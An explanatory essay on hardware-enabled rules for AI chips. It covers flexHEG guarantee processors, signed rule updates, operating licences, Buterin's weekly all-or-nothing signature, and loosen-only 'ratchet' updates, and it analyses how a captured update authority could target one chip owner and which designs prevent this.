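# Hardware limits that stop AI chip rule updates from targeting named owners

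## How the rules on AI chips would be updated, and how an updater could single out an owner

AI developers train and run their largest models on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators, which they buy by the tens of thousands and connect in data centres. Because only a handful of companies make these chips and large projects need so many, researchers in AI governance have proposed building rules into the hardware. A chip might, for instance, stop any training run that exceeds a set amount of computation. Nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years, so the proposals let somebody change the rules after the chips are sold. Whoever controls the updates could also use them to restrict or switch off a rival's chips.

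Two hardware limits would narrow an updater's power to single out an owner. One would require every chip to get the same rule. The other would let an update loosen the restrictions on a chip but never tighten them. How much either would achieve depends on how a new rule reaches a chip and takes effect there.

### The parts of a governed chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The system would check or enforce rules on how a chip runs and accept new rules over time. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work, and David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors, came up with the original concept. FlexHEG is still a proposal, although there is a partial prototype that monitors a chip's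 power draw.

An ordinary AI chip does the arithmetic. The guarantee processor, a much smaller general-purpose processor, would ideally sit between that chip and everything it communicates with. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt and sign messages, check the work against the rules, and block work that breaks them. The companion engineering report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), favours putting it in the network interface controller, which connects a chip to the wider cluster, because outside firms could modify or replace that part on existing machines. A suspicious foreign government could audit a small, simple open-source processor, whereas the design of a full accelerator is a trade secret.

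A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone breaks in, sensors trigger a wipe of the secret keys, and a stricter configuration also destroys the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The enclosure is the least certain part of the design. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they could not estimate what it would cost per device.

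The ruleset is whatever rules the guarantee processor currently enforces. A simple ruleset would cap the computation used to train a single model, which requires counting operations across thousands of chips. Each guarantee processor would attach a log to any data it sends to another chip, listing how many operations each chip had contributed to that data, and the receiving processor would merge the log with its own. The log has to list each chip separately to avoid double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back, a single running total would give 5,000 instead of 3,000.

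Petrie and colleagues also describe a milder configuration, in which the guarantee processor only produces evidence of what a chip has done and blocks nothing. They think this version would give states no new coercive power. Targeting becomes a problem when chips enforce rules that someone other than the owner can change.

### An update, step by step

The update authority is the person, body or group whose signatures a chip requires before it accepts a new ruleset. The authority writes the ruleset as firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device. Each member who approves it then uses a secret private key to sign a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. To check a signature, the chip needs only the matching public key, which it stores.

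Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check. The chip stores a list of n authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required, k. When a signed file arrives, the guarantee processor computes the file's hash and goes through the signatures. It skips any from a signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted, and tests the rest against the signers' public keys. It accepts the file once it has k valid signatures from different signers, and rejects it if the signatures run out first. With n = 5 and k = 3, it takes any three of the five institutions to change the rules.

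The code checks only who signed the file, so a firmware file that disables every chip on a list of serial numbers passes just as a bug fix does. The code also doesn't check which chip it is running on, so a file with enough signatures is valid on every chip that has the same list of signers. Petrie and Aarne suggest refinements, such as requiring a supermajority for whole-system changes and a smaller majority for moving a parameter within a preset range. They also allow an update to change the list of signers or the number k, so a group that gathers k signatures once could remove its opponents from the list and exclude them from every later vote.

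After checking the signature, the chip applies rollback protection. It keeps a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. Without this, an owner who disliked version 8 could go back to version 7, which still has a valid signature.

An owner can still leave a new file uninstalled and continue under the old rules, so a mandatory system needs some form of expiry. One form is an update lifetime, a period after which the ruleset lapses. The chip must then install a new ruleset, stop, or fall back to a baseline ruleset, which is a fixed set of computations that are always permitted. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example, and would let the authority shorten or lengthen the period through an update.

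The other form is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or runs under restrictions. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence also carries a minimum version number, and the guarantee processor blocks the chip if the licence has expired or the installed firmware is older than that minimum. For example, a chip running version 7 receives a 90-day licence on 1 March. On 15 March the authority publishes version 8, and every licence it signs from then on requires version 8. The owner can keep using version 7 until the old licence expires on 30 May. After that, no new licence will work until the owner installs version 8.

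Long licences can delay a rule change or an urgent security patch by months, while short ones burden operators. Licences need no internet connection, because a signed file is equally valid from a memory stick, and an isolated data centre could receive one through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The chip does need a trustworthy way to measure time. If it lacks a secure clock and counts processor cycles instead, an owner could leave chips idle and save up running time for later.

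Licence expiry also gives the authority a way to shut a chip down remotely. The owner controls every wire into the building, so it can block a message that orders a chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable method, since the chip then stops without receiving any message.

### Why the rules can change, and what capture means

One reason to allow updates is that AI changes faster than law does. A computation cap that is sensible this year may be pointless once developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation, and Petrie and colleagues want governments to be able to respond without negotiating a new treaty each time. Security is another reason, because nobody writes firmware of this kind without mistakes, and a chip that accepts no updates keeps its flaws permanently.

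The same feature gives great power to whoever controls the signatures. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive global regime "would have significant potential for abuse", and their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. Capture happens when a faction takes over or misuses the update authority to act against its rivals. A government that alone holds the keys might use them against a company that backs the opposition, or against foreign owners in a trade dispute. In an international body, k members might agree to hold back a country outside their group. The tamper sensors and the signature check would not stop this, because the signatures would be genuine and every chip would work as designed.

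### Rules as functions, and five ways to single out an owner

A rule can be written as a function, R(w, s, d), whose value is allow, slow down or block. The variable w describes the workload, meaning how many operations have gone into a model so far, how many chips are working on the job and which training method is in use. The variable s covers facts that all chips share, such as the date, and d covers facts about one device, such as its identity key, location and registered owner. A rule that blocks any training run above 10^26 operations depends on w alone. If the cap ends on a certain date, the rule also depends on s, and if chips in one country are exempt, it also depends on d.

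A uniform rule is the same on every governed chip and does not depend on who owns it. In the notation, the authority installs one R everywhere, and swapping one owner's identity for another's inside d never changes the result. Cluster size is hard to classify because the number of chips joined on a job is a property of the workload, but an owner can hardly change the size of a cluster without rebuilding a data centre, so in practice it is close to a fact about the owner.

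An invented fleet of 1,000,000 governed chips with five owners makes the possibilities concrete.

| Owner | Chips | Share of fleet | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 40% | above 100,000 chips |
| B | 300,000 | 30% | above 100,000 chips |
| C | 200,000 | 20% | above 100,000 chips |
| D | 50,000 | 5% | one cluster of 50,000 |
| E | 50,000 | 5% | below 10,000 chips |

Suppose a faction has captured the update authority and wants to stop only D. It has five ways to do this.

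The simplest method is a per-device licence. If each operating licence contains one chip's identity, the authority can sign 950,000 ordinary licences and 50,000 that permit only trivial jobs. Petrie and colleagues deliberately include this kind of power in their design as "discretionary enforcement". An authority may have good reason to act against one developer for something that no chip can observe, such as breaking a regulation or failing an audit.

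The authority could instead leave licences alone and sign a rule that checks each device's identity. All million chips would install the same file, which contains a list of 50,000 identity keys and an instruction to block those devices. A rule that checks location would work nearly as well. Timing a signal between a chip and a trusted landmark server usually locates the chip only to within a country, but a landmark close to D's site could locate it far more precisely.

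Proxy targeting singles out an owner with a rule that names nobody. The authority bans jobs on clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips and gives a technical reason. A, B and C are above the band and E is below it, so the ban affects only D. The function uses only w and is the same on every chip.

Selective delivery can single out an owner without an unusual rule. The authority signs a harmless uniform ruleset and sends it to A, B, C and E but not to D, whose chips stop when their current ruleset expires. This works only while the other owners keep the file from D, since one copy would update all of D's chips. Publishing the updates, the simplest distribution method Petrie and Aarne describe, would prevent it.

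The last method is withheld renewal, in which the authority lets D's licences run out and issues no new ones. This works only if licences belong to particular chips. If a signature were valid on either every chip or none, the authority could not refuse D without refusing everyone. Withheld renewal also leaves little evidence. A licence proves that somebody signed it, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving the absence of a signature would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. Location checks could single out an owner in a similar way. If a chip runs only after a landmark server has answered its signal, the server's operator can shut the chip down by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous, but note that the operator could refuse to answer any signal that does not identify its sender.

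### What exists in December 2026

No chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that accepts usage rules from an outside authority, but part of the technology already exists. A chip with secure boot checks its firmware at start-up and runs it only if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne thought it might be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that needs periodic authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Purpose-built hardware is further off. They estimated that integrated guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer began serious work.

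The closest existing system is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers prove the identity and location of their hardware to US export auditors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program on the server that reads data from the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On the two newest chip generations it also provides cryptographic proof that the components are genuine. The program only reports data and does not restrict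 the chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia denied at launch that the software contained a kill switch. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for ignoring it.

US lawmakers are moving to regulate where AI chips are, but not how they are used. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad, to prevent diversion to China and other countries of concern. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has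 passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee approved in March, which gives the department up to a year to act and accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including on-site audits.

The toughest option is a location signal that a chip sends when it comes online. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles and could be added with a software update. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the mandates, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker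 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Location reporting alone does not let anyone stop a chip, and the drafters seem to have intended this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found that an earlier draft barred any feature that could disable a chip without due process and left performance throttling to a later study. Foster wants to go further. He once described to Reuters a plan to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence, and he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill has not yet been introduced, so it is unclear who would sign the licences and whether each would apply to a single chip.

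## The case for one rule for every chip

A faction that can write a rule for one owner can avoid its own restriction, but not if every rule has to cover every chip. Suppose owner A captures the update authority in the invented fleet and wants to stop D from training large models. D has 50,000 chips, so a limit on job size would have to be below 50,000 chips to hurt D. The same limit would stop A from using its 400,000 chips together on one job, so A would lose far more than D.

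Petrie and colleagues expect that a ruleset "would generally be the same for everyone", and infer that whoever sets the rules could not easily exert arbitrary power over one actor. They contrast rulesets, which test something the chip can measure, with the discretionary powers in their design, such as operating licences, which depend on somebody's opinion of the owner.

Uniform rules would also make judging owners less important. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the chips block forbidden work, even a rogue owner cannot break the rules, so governments have less need to control who gets the hardware. A targeted system requires someone to keep sorting owners into trusted and untrusted, and every decision is a chance to favour a friend. Smaller states could also put more trust in a powerful state's promises about AI under uniform rules, because that state could not easily abandon the common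 ruleset on its own.

Dalrymple's original concept went further by having the chip check everything itself and send nothing back, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Each ruleset would also restrict what later rulesets could contain. Petrie and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to visit early devices occasionally, which would require a register of owners and locations, and they think limits on future rulesets are most likely infeasible at first. Without such limits, whether every chip gets the same rules depends on how the update authority behaves, because the signature check would still accept a file that blocks D's 50,000 chips by name.

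### Buterin's weekly signature

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes a scheme that would use cryptography to treat all owners alike. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a small trusted module, and would keep running only if the module received three out of three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be tied to any device, so nobody could practically authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

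He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year of emergency effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The remaining 1 to 10% is mostly computing that he would rather leave alone, because he wants to avoid putting kill switches in consumer laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries. All the governed chips would stop. Signers who wanted a milder cut could sign one week in ten, which would reduce every owner's running time by 90%.

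Buterin's scheme responds to two problems he sees in AI regulation. The first is that rules go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, but he notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for only $6 million. The second is that a government's safety rules would by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

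A weekly signature partly avoids both problems. It contains no threshold that could become outdated, and Buterin expects limits on hardware to stay relevant because the quality of AI has depended on computing power through several generations. Because the same signature works on every machine, it is also difficult to exempt one user. He thinks a law ordering a shutdown would be much more likely to end up with exemptions for the military and others.

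Buterin also objects to the thinking behind export controls, which he summarises as trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its computing power. Buterin fears that this would combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised control. If someone has to impose limits, he would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing" and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate.

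Buterin's claim about exemptions holds only for chips that contain the module. An army that obtained chips without it would need no exemption, and Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make chips could gradually leave any such agreement by producing ungoverned ones again. Buterin would rely on random inspections to verify the scheme. An army seeking to escape the rules would then need a secret supply of hardware, which is slower to arrange and harder to hide than an exemption written into law.

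Two of his other reasons concern the burden on ordinary users. He expects the ability to pause to do little harm to developers until somebody uses it. He also expects the nuisance of going online each week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This seems a weak safeguard, because phones and laptops are online most of the time and a weekly signature is a tiny file.

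Buterin would start with legal liability for the harm that AI causes, and would turn to the hardware scheme only if he were convinced that liability was too weak. He says that both have flaws and can only be temporary, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. He treats the scheme as an emergency brake, and relies on defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation for lasting protection.

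Buterin's proposal requires all three signatures for chips to keep running, so any one signer can stop them by refusing to sign. In general, if chips need k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 signers can stop them, so a three-of-five rule would take three. Each extra required signer in Buterin's proposal is another party that can halt the chips. Extra signers have the opposite effect in the multilateral ruleset that Petrie and colleagues describe, because there the signatures approve a new restriction and each added signer makes it harder to impose. Under Buterin's proposal, one captured body could stop the world's industrial AI chips, although it could not choose whose chips to stop. Whether the shared loss would deter it is a separate question.

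### What the chip may read

Buterin describes the all-or-nothing property but not the details that would make it hold. For a signal to treat every chip alike, the function R(w, s, d) must ignore the workload w and the device d and depend only on s, the facts that all chips share. Chips that run the same check on the same inputs always reach the same result, so every input to the check has to be identical across the fleet.

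The signed message should contain one fixed permission and a week number, such as "run, week 41". It must have no field for a serial number, owner or region. Even an empty field would be risky, because someone could later fill it with a list of devices.

All chips need the same three public keys. If the factory stored different keys in D's 50,000 chips, the three bodies could sign every week with their usual private keys and never use the ones that match D's chips. D would then be offline even though no signature named a device. D can check for this by loading a signature that A's machines have already accepted. This test would not reveal an extra key on A's chips. With such a key, A could use signatures that work nowhere else to keep running during a pause, and only an inspection of A's modules would expose it.

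The chip also has to determine which week it is. If it got the time from a server, the server's operator could falsely tell D's chips that their week was over. The clock therefore belongs inside the tamper-proof enclosure. It must also keep running when the chip is off. If it counted only running hours, an owner could leave a spare chip off, save 52 weekly messages for it, and then use them to run it for a year into a pause.

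No chip has to identify itself, because an owner can copy the week's signature from any other owner. This is the main difference from a location check, which depends on a response from one server. Inspectors can also keep a register of every chip and its owner without affecting the signal, because the check doesn't use the register.

The firmware that runs the check must also be fixed. If the three bodies can replace it, they can sign a new version that reads serial numbers, and that signature would be all-or-nothing too. Bugs in fixed firmware are permanent, but a module that only reads a clock and tests three signatures needs little code.

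### How proof of publication works

Even with identical keys and a fixed check, the signers could announce a pause, then secretly sign "run, week 41" and give the file only to A. All million chips would accept the file, but only A would have it. Buterin's optional remedy is to require proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers copy and extend by agreement.

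He does not spell out the steps, but standard cryptography supplies them:

1. The three bodies post the week's signatures to the ledger as an entry.
2. The ledger bundles its entries into blocks, and each block has a short header containing a single hash computed from all the entries. Anyone can show that an entry belongs to a block by supplying a few intermediate hashes. For a block of 1,024 entries, ten are enough.
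3. The computers that maintain the ledger vote on each block and sign its header, which proves that the network accepted it.
4. Somebody compresses these checks into a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The module can test this short proof and doesn't have to follow the whole ledger.

The module would reject any permission that came without such a proof, so the secret file would be useless to A. Once the signatures were on the ledger, D could read them as easily as A could. However, the remedy would make the ledger a new point of failure. Its voters could halt the fleet by refusing to include the entry, and a module with fixed firmware might stop working if the ledger changed its format.

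### An on/off signal is different from uniform rules

"Treating every chip the same" can describe two different designs. An all-or-nothing signature determines which chips an approval reaches, while a uniform rule limits what the approved rule can depend on. For example, every chip accepts an ordinary firmware signature, but the file it approves can still block one owner by name. Conversely, every chip can run the same ruleset while each needs its own licence to operate.

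In Buterin's scheme, the function depends only on s. A uniform ruleset may depend on w in any way, and only d is excluded. The table compares the two designs when a captured authority wants to stop only D. For uniform rules, it assumes that every chip gets the same rule and that the authority issues no per-device licences.

| Way to single out D | Weekly on/off signal | Uniform rules of any content |
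|---|---|---|
| Per-device licence | Closed, because the message names no device | Closed by assumption |
| Rule that checks device identity | Closed while the module's firmware stays fixed | Closed only if something stops a rule from reading identity |
| Proxy targeting | Closed, because the message contains no rule | Open |
| Selective delivery | Closed if chips require proof of publication, otherwise open while the other owners keep the file from D | The same |
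| Withheld renewal | Closed, because withholding the signature stops everyone | Closed if each renewal is one signed file, valid on every chip |

With the on/off signal, stopping D's 50,000 chips means stopping all 1,000,000, and 95% of the stopped chips belong to other owners. A large owner is less protected, because if the target is A, other owners hold only 60% of the stopped chips.

The signal resists proxy targeting because it carries no information about the work, which also makes it a crude tool. A week without signatures would stop a drug company's simulations along with a dangerous training run. A uniform ruleset could cap the computation that goes into one model without affecting the simulations. That precision is a large part of what Petrie and colleagues want from updatable rules, but it also lets an authority write a rule to fit one owner's habits.

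Petrie and colleagues' idea of irrevocably allowed workloads would soften a general shutdown. Authorities would sign popular models and common simulations as safe, and chips could always run them, so most chips that serve customers could work without an operating licence. If every chip accepted the same list, owners would still be treated equally and a pause would be much less disruptive. But somebody would have to choose which models to approve, and each model has an owner, so the choice could become a way to favour one company. Petrie and colleagues also warn that an approval nobody can withdraw is risky, because a model's dangers may appear long after its release.

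### Later proposals

Buterin's weekly signal appears to have had little influence on later plans to slow AI. The most similar plan is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that for perhaps ten years, chipmakers would replace chips that can train new frontier models with inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. Members of the group add in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the older training chips would be phased out once production of the new ones had grown. They estimate that going significantly beyond today's frontier models in secret would require hundreds of thousands of chips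 for months or years.

This plan builds the limit into the chip's design, so every buyer gets the same restriction and there is no signature for anyone to withhold. That makes it safer from capture after the sale than Buterin's scheme, but harder to reverse, since ending the pause would mean manufacturing new hardware. Some of the chips would run only approved models, so someone would still have to approve them. The group also suggests internationally governed scientific preserves for training-capable chips, and someone would have to decide who could use them.

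Other plans from 2026 rely on people for enforcement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring US companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published code and results. Outside auditors would check the shares. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify how each company says it uses its computing power, then limit the share that goes to making models more capable. Every company could face the same percentages, but that would depend on the auditors and the government behind them.

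Members of Congress from both parties have instead introduced "kill switch" bills that would ensure developers can suspend or shut down their own products, according to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*. Separate switches lack the protection of a single rule for every chip, because whoever can order one company to use its switch can leave the others running.

Buterin still favours slowing down. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes his post of 8 November, which called slower expansion of computing power "quite net good". He estimated that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. He was defending the movement against new data centres, days after voters in ten US states had decided 41 local ballot measures on them. Local bans treat companies very unequally, because they affect only those that want to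 build in a particular place and leave existing fleets untouched.

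## The case for updates that can only loosen limits

A uniform rule stops a captured authority from choosing whose chips to restrict, but the authority can still restrict everyone's. That might suit a faction that needs AI chips less than its rivals do. A loosen-only update, or ratchet, would remove this power because the authority could relax limits but never tighten them. The rules in force when an owner buys a chip would then be the strictest the owner ever faces.

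Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third flexHEG report, discuss the ratchet as a rule that constrains future rules. They would like such rules to exclude every kind of abuse, but they find it difficult to define in precise technical terms what it means for a ruleset to disadvantage a particular state. They consider a ratchet relatively more feasible because it requires only a comparison of what a chip would run before and after an update, with no judgment about who gains. Owners would no longer need to fear that a later update might add an abusive demand, such as reporting to somebody's server.

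### What counts as loosening

Let P(d) be the set of workloads that chip d will run before an update, and P′(d) the set it will run afterwards. The update satisfies the ratchet if P(d) ⊆ P′(d) for every chip d, meaning that each chip will still run everything it would have run before the update.

Raising a cap from 10^25 to 10^26 operations per model only loosens limits. An update that raises the cap to 10^26 but also bans reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, does not qualify, because the chip could previously run small jobs of that kind. This is true even if nearly every owner would welcome the exchange. Slowing the chip also counts as tightening, so an update cannot cut it to a tenth of its speed, even if every job stays legal.

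Adding a condition also tightens a chip's limits. Suppose an update lets a chip run the same jobs as before, but only after reporting each one to a regulator. The chip could no longer run those jobs unreported, so the update would be blocked. For the same reason, an authority could never add operating licences to chips sold without them. Aarne and Petrie regard this as desirable for preventing abuse, but also as a possibly serious limitation.

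### Three ways for a chip to enforce it

The simplest chip would store a number, such as the largest amount of computation it allows for one model, and accept a signed replacement only if the new number is at least as high. Rollback protection already works this way with version numbers. With a stored cap of 10^26, the chip would reject a file that set it to 5 × 10^25, no matter who had signed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a preset range for parameter changes, which comes close to this, but a chip that could only loosen its limits would use the current value as the bottom of that range.

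A chip can easily check that an update doesn't lower a numerical cap, but the code that counts operations toward the cap has to stay fixed. If an update could make the chip count every operation twice, a cap of 10^26 operations would allow owners only half as much computation. A single number also can't exempt a particular workload, but the chip could keep a list of approved workloads that updates can add to and not delete from.

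Voluntary installation needs no new code. The authority publishes its updates, chips neither expire nor require a minimum version, and each owner decides what to install. Aarne and Petrie point out that this works as a ratchet in practice, because owners will switch only when an update gives them options they want. Owners can also judge trade-offs that a chip could not. An owner who never uses reinforcement learning might accept a ban on it in return for ten times the computation. That update does not strictly meet the definition of one that only loosens limits, since the chip loses some permitted work, but the owner chose to accept the loss.

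An owner's freedom to decline an update can protect them less than it appears to. Rollback protection makes each installation permanent, so an owner who later discovers a hidden restriction cannot return to the earlier version. Other people can also make it hard to refuse. Aarne and Petrie themselves suggest that chips used for AI development could withhold advanced models from any chip that cannot prove it runs a later version with controls on how people use those models. A government could order owners in its territory to install an update, and the chip could not detect whether they had agreed freely.

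Another design follows from the definition, although Aarne and Petrie do not describe it. The chip could keep its old ruleset alongside the new one and run any job that either allows. After the update it would permit P(d) ∪ P′(d), which always includes everything in P(d). For example, suppose the old ruleset allows any job up to 10^25 operations, and the new one allows only jobs up to 10^26 whose model has passed a safety test. The chip would run all jobs up to 10^25, plus tested ones up to 10^26. If the authority signed a file blocking D's 50,000 chips by serial number, the file would have no effect, because the old ruleset would still allow D's work.

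With this design the chip never has to work out whether an update only loosens the limits. No general method can determine, for two arbitrary programs, whether one permits everything the other does. But the chip would have to store and run its past rulesets, so after twenty updates it might check a job against twenty-one of them. The small piece of code that combines the results would have to be stored where no update could replace it. Nobody could withdraw a permission that turned out to be a mistake.

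### A strict start after a major incident

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, which allows updates only to loosen limits, would be unreasonable in many cases because governments would more naturally start with permissive rules and add restrictions as evidence of a danger came in. But they describe one situation in which a ratchet could make sense.

In their scenario, a major incident convinces governments that the risks of advanced AI are real but leaves them very unsure how large those risks are. They respond by treating large computing jobs as dangerous unless there is reason to think otherwise. The first ruleset bans every workload above a moderate amount of computation, and each later update adds exceptions for particular kinds of work, so the ruleset becomes a list of what chips may do.

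The restrictions would arrive gradually, because almost none of the world's AI chips would have them at first. The first restricted chips would go to data centres that only run specific approved models for users, a task called inference. Frontier research, paused after the incident, would later move to the new chips. Further updates would allow more kinds of inference and important work unrelated to AI, until restricted chips could handle almost all inference.

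Under this plan, research would have to pause while most hardware was still unrestricted, so the chips would not enforce the pause. The plan also depends on an incident leading to agreement, which the incidents of 2026 have not done. Nautilus reported in November that events such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had led the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to call for slower training, but that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

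The hardwired pause that researchers proposed in October resembles the scenario because some of its chips would run only approved models. But its training limit is built into the circuits, whereas updates alone could take Aarne and Petrie's chips from a near-total ban to general use. However, their initial threshold might become too generous as algorithms improve.

### Why expiry breaks the ratchet

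Allowing updates only to loosen limits works only if a ruleset stays valid until the owner replaces it. In the basic flexHEG configuration, the chip locks when its ruleset's lifetime runs out. An authority can therefore reduce the limit to zero by signing no new ruleset, even if every update it has issued loosened the limit. To prevent this, the set of permitted workloads must never shrink over time, with or without an update.

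If rulesets expired, even the design that combines them would only delay new restrictions. Suppose a chip installs ruleset 7 on 1 March with a lifetime of 90 days, and the authority signs a much stricter ruleset 8 on 15 March. The owner installs ruleset 8 and loses nothing at first, because the chip still runs whatever either ruleset allows. On 30 May ruleset 7 expires, leaving only ruleset 8, so the restriction takes effect 76 days after the authority signed it.

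Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes hardware that makes this problem especially clear. He would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across an AI chip, each controlling some essential part of its circuitry. Every block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each authorised operation subtracts one, and at zero the block halts the circuitry it controls. The chip needs a steady supply of licences to keep running, so the issuer can stop it without writing a restrictive rule. Each licence is issued for a fresh random number generated by one block, so the issuer can refuse a single chip and supply the rest. Petrie also notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently.

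He wants to stop thieves and smugglers from using chips, and a default of "off" suits that purpose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also recommends operating licences that a chip can check offline, with the chip throttled or shut off when its licence expires. Any such proposal conflicts with a ratchet, because it stops thieves through the authority's power to let permissions run out.

One solution is to abolish expiry, but that gives up the only reliable way to stop a chip remotely. Another is to make renewal very easy. Aarne and Petrie would let a fraction of the approvers renew the current ruleset. In the simplest version, one approver's signature would be enough, so the chips would lock only if all the approvers refused.

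Aarne and Petrie see a danger in single-signature extensions. All the approvers might agree on a stricter ruleset after learning of a new risk, and one of them might then secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in its own data centres. Under a ratchet, this would achieve little, because a new ruleset is never stricter than the old one. Single-signature extensions therefore suit a ratchet better than they suit Aarne and Petrie's system. Each extension would still need to apply to every chip, since one that listed device identities could leave out D's chips. Extensions also offer no protection if one faction controls all the approvers.

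Expiry does no harm when it ends a restriction instead of a permission. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a stricter ruleset for a fixed period and cannot undo the choice early. The owner can use the chips to prove to rivals that the commitment exists, and the rivals can make the same one. When the period ends, the chips' earlier limits apply again. Owners could tighten their own limits this way even if the authority could only loosen them.

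### The baseline ruleset

If governments insist on expiry, they can limit the damage by having the chip fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners certain uses of their chips that no later ruleset could remove. For instance, an authority that disliked what a sufficiently small model wrote could not stop everyone from running it. The guarantee holds only if updates cannot change the baseline.

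One part of the baseline would allow any computation on a small enough cluster, because small amounts of computing are hard to deny to anyone. Criminals and terrorists can always get some unrestricted chips, so Aarne and Petrie would set the maximum cluster size at roughly what such people could obtain anyway, for example by connecting consumer graphics cards.

To apply this rule, a chip has to know how many others it is working with. Petrie and Aarne give a procedure for forming encrypted clusters that could supply the answer:

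1. The operator declares a map of which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map, lists the chips it needs to send data to, and looks up their public keys.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts that key so that only the listed chips can recover it, and sends it to them.
4. From then on it encrypts its outgoing data with the session key, which is useless to any chip that is not on the list.

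A processor following the baseline could count the chips on the map and stop if there were more than, say, 1,000. For the lookup in the second step, Petrie and Aarne suggest either asking an external governance system for permission or consulting a local table. A baseline would need the local table, because if the chips had to ask permission to form even a small cluster, whoever ran the external system could take away the guaranteed computing by not replying.

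The chip must also confirm that its cluster's connection to the outside is slow. Otherwise an owner could divide a huge machine into 1,000-chip sections that still exchange data at full speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal that came out of a US Commerce Department request for comment, to keep the links between chips below 1 gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorised group, or pod. The fastest links on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, carry 900 gigabytes per second, and its connection to the broader network carries 128. The paper calls such limits technically contentious and notes that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist yet.

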